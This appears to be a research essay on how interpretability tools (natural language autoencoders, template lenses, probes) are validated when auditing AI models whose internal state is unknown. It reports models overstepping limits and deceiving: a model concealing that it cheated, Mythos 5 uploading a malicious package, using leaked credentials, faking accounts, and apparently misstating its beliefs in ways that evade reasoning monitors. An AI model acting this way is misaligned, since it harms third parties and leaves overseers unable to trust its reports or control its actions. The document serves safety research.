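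The better detector would lower an auditor's suspicion from 10% to about 1%, but 10% was already close to the limit. Repeating the test on many denials would help only if the detector's errors were unrelated, and it might miss every denial from a model that had learned to deny one secret.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that the strong hope is out of reach with current methods, but that the weak hope remains plausible. The weak hope still depends on how well detectors work on models under pressure to evade them. They propose contests in which one side trains models to lie undetected and the other tries to catch them. None of the 13 organisms was trained against the detectors, so the results for trained lies may still be too optimistic.

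## Readings on production models whose state is unknown

A developer auditing a model before release has no label for the internal state being measured, because nobody has implanted a behaviour for the auditors to find or verified what the model believes. Developers still take internal readings, and they judge the accuracy of those readings using other kinds of evidence.

### Readings in pre-release audits

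*Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarizes the system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview. It describes an early version that accidentally saw a forbidden answer in a database. The model submitted that answer but widened its confidence interval so it would not look suspiciously precise. Features (patterns in the activations linked to particular concepts) for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active. A tool that describes activations in words produced "generating a strategic response to cheat while maintaining plausible deniability".

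Anthropic already knew that the model had seen the answer, so these readings matter mainly as evidence of its motive. Readers can't weigh that evidence without knowing how often the same features are active when a model honestly reports uncertainty or reads about someone cheating.

The descriptions come from a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of two language models. The first turns an activation into a short text, and the second estimates the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair when the estimate is close to the original activation.

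Anthropic also used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The NLAs revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so, according to Noqta's *Anthropic Translates Claude's Thoughts Into Plain English With Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

Anthropic reports testing NLAs on a known case, a benchmark built around a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with NLAs did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. This shows that NLA descriptions can help an investigator find an implanted problem, which the investigator can then confirm in other ways. The result doesn't give an error rate for a single description, such as one implying that a model thinks it is being tested.

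### Can a reader tell a true description from a false one?

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (October 2026) tested individual claims more directly. Researchers usually judge an NLA by how well it rebuilds activations, but the study proves that no such score can guarantee that a person will understand the text correctly. If the model that writes the text always wrote "copyright" for "trademark", and the model that rebuilds the activations always translated it back, the rebuilt activations would be just as good but a human reader would be misled.

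The study therefore used line-ups, in which one account of a conversation is true and up to eight rivals each change one or two of its claims. A rival might replace "reality-shifting" with "time-travelling". The rivals are as specific and fluent as the true account, so the judge, a language model, can't succeed by choosing the most detailed one. The judge reads either the NLA's description or the conversation and picks an account. The score is the share of rivals that the true account beats, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5.

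Because the rivals are all edits of one text, a judge might spot the original without any evidence. To measure this, the study repeated each test with evidence from the wrong conversation and used the result as a floor:

gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model:

| What the judge read | Score | Floor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation | 0.999 | 0.603 | 99.7% |
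| The NLA's description | 0.615 | 0.563 | 12.0% |

Descriptions gave a gain of about 25% for a second model, Gemma 3 12B. They were much better for identifying which conversation an activation came from, scoring 0.857 for Qwen. They kept the general subject but lost most of the detail that distinguished a true account from a similar but false one.

An auditor can read a conversation without an NLA, so the study also tested whether a hint caused a model's answer, which the conversation does not reveal. The models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, such as a professor's opinion. If a model answers B without the hint but D when the hint points to D, the hint caused the answer. If it answers B both without the hint and when the hint points to B, the hint did not cause the answer. The transcripts with hints look alike in both cases, and the label comes from a separate run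 without the hint.

A linear probe could partly separate these cases, with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.73 for Qwen and 0.76 to 0.87 for Gemma. Some of this performance could come from detecting wrong answers, since hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option. But on one set of questions where detecting wrong answers could not help, the probe still reached 0.84 for Qwen, with an interval of 0.67 to 0.96. The relevant information was therefore probably in the activations, yet none of the NLA descriptions for either model mentioned a hint.

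The study used one NLA per model and read each activation at a single position, so other NLAs may do better. It also lacks ground truth about internal state, a limitation stated in the paper. Its labels come from the conversation text or from a run without the hint, and neither method can label what a model plans or intends.

### Mythos 5 on the real internet

Anthropic has since used NLAs to investigate serious misconduct by a finished model. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's network. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a real security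 company's database.

Throughout, the model's written reasoning mostly described its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic used NLAs and a second tool, the template lens, to look for signs of a different, unstated belief. The lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word.

- The lens showed raised readings for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched text.
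- For 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where the reasoning called the environment simulated, NLA descriptions indicated that it was real.

In one example, the model wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, while the NLA described a real one. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own, but weak evidence that the model's statements did not fully match its internal state.

Another possible explanation for the NLA result is that the NLA itself recognised the payment page as real, whatever the original model had concluded. The page was real, and the part of an NLA that writes descriptions is a fine-tuned copy of the model, so it might recognise a real website from the details in an activation. Anthropic found that other copies of Mythos 5, shown the incident's evidence one piece at a time, judged 79% of it to come from real systems. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language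 Autoencoders* cites evidence that tools of this kind often report their own knowledge instead of the monitored model's.

"Real" and "simulated" also differ by a single claim, and the descriptions in that study mostly lost distinctions of that kind. Unless we know how often the same NLA outputs "real" during exercises that are in fact simulated, the 19% could be a sign of hidden doubt or an ordinary false positive rate.

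Anthropic used a comparison of this kind for another model from a separate incident. It asked the model whether it would continue if it knew its target was real. In 210 responses, the model said it would not attack real targets but carried on anyway, and 10 of these gave a stable NLA signal of rationalising, or inventing excuses. Anthropic found no reliable signal in responses where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. This is the right sort of control, but it may have been small, because the model said it would spare real targets in only 15 other responses to that question. If those 15 were the whole control group, it would contain no signals about 48% of the time even if its true rate were the same as in the 210 responses.

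### Substitutes for labels

When an NLA and the template lens point to the same concept, Anthropic treats the agreement as meaningful evidence that the activations encode it. That is reasonable, but a model can encode an idea without believing it. For example, a model arguing that a website is simulated may have to represent the possibility that the site is real, and both tools could detect that.

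Agreement between methods is most useful when they are unlikely to make the same mistake. If two tools each have a 10% false positive rate and their errors are unrelated, both will give a false positive in 1% of negative cases. If the same feature of the text misleads both, the figure could be as high as 10%. Follow-up questions are a more independent check because they don't use activations. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when told that its reply was a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. This effect is in the same direction as the internal readings and, like them, is small.

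If a reading reliably comes before misconduct, an AI developer can use it as a warning without knowing exactly what it measures. But a state that seems important may predict very little. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) showed this when it investigated a different attack by Mythos 5, on a software developer. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the model just before the attack and simulated its tool responses so that nothing reached the internet. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the software developer was a real person with no connection to the test.

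After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that attacking would be harmful and out of scope, but it still attacked in every sample with 16 edits. So even a perfect probe for whether the model would call the attack harmful could not have been used to predict whether it would attack.

Even a reading that predicted attacks might be measuring something other than belief, such as persistence. In the PyPI incident, a reminder to stay within the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Similarly, vegetative patients with high PCI readings recover more often, but this doesn't show that they were conscious during the test.

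If a belief drives an action, changing the belief should change the action. Anthropic replayed the moment before Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package, adding evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the test environment about 45% of the time with or without the added evidence. Either the belief had little influence on the action or the model's words didn't reliably reflect its belief. When a line of output stated outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

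These edits change what a model reads, and researchers have to infer how its internal state changes. Researchers can also write the start of the model's reasoning. The second model broke off its attack in 5.5% of ordinary replays and in every replay where its reasoning began with a statement that the target was real. This shows that the belief, once stated, can stop the attack, but not what the model originally believed.

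Changing the activations directly, as in concept injection, would be a closer test of an internal reading. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether newer Claude models attacked less often in replays because of better training or greater awareness of being evaluated. Direct changes could help resolve this. If researchers suppressed a model's representation of being tested and its attack rate rose, that would support the evaluation-awareness explanation. They would also need to suppress unrelated representations to the same degree, to check whether any disruption of that size had the same effect.

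### Confirmed misconduct as a reference case

Incidents like these could supply reference cases that researchers don't have to build. During UK AISI's test in July 2026, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. AISI found no resulting harm. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and then traced the cause. As with an interview after surgery, the confirmation came later and did not depend on the metric researchers might want to test.

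These cases also lack the traces that narrow training leaves in model organisms. Researchers who have the weights and the full transcript can run the text through the model again to recover its activations, so they can test tools developed after the case occurred.

In the AISI test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other 34 runs can serve as a comparison. Even if a reading taken early in each run separated the two groups perfectly, the true miss rate on similar runs could be as high as 28%, and the false positive rate as high as 8%, by the formula used for PCI. All 43 runs also come from one model, so the result would be weak evidence about others.

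AISI's October investigation of this incident drew on the models' actions, written reasoning and answers to questions. The NLA and template lens readings of Mythos 5 come from the separate PyPI incident, so they can't establish what the model believed in AISI's test.

Natural cases are rare and hard to find. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one incident. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts picked out 9.2 million for closer review and found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about, but no others as severe.

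The search method also affects which cases turn up. Anthropic tested monitors that look for sabotage and recklessness in a model's written reasoning. These monitors would have missed the PyPI incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A collection of cases found by such monitors would leave out those with the most misleading reasoning, where an accurate internal reading would be most valuable.

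Even a confirmed incident establishes only what the model did. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that soon after the AISI test, researchers were still unsure when the agent had understood that its actions were real. Järviniemi and colleagues later found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for calling the developer simulated. For example, it inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the project's maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too. The team interprets this as support for motivated reasoning, in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue. That could mean the model deceived itself or wrote excuses it did not believe. In many other attacks, the models' reasoning never mentioned possible harm.

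Anthropic changed its interpretation of the PyPI incident. In July it said that Claude had apparently attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. By September it regretted making such strong claims about belief based only on what the model had said. What Claude did was equally certain in both months. Researchers could therefore use these incidents to calibrate a warning of reckless action, but to calibrate a lie detector, they would need to know what the model believed when it called the internet a simulation.
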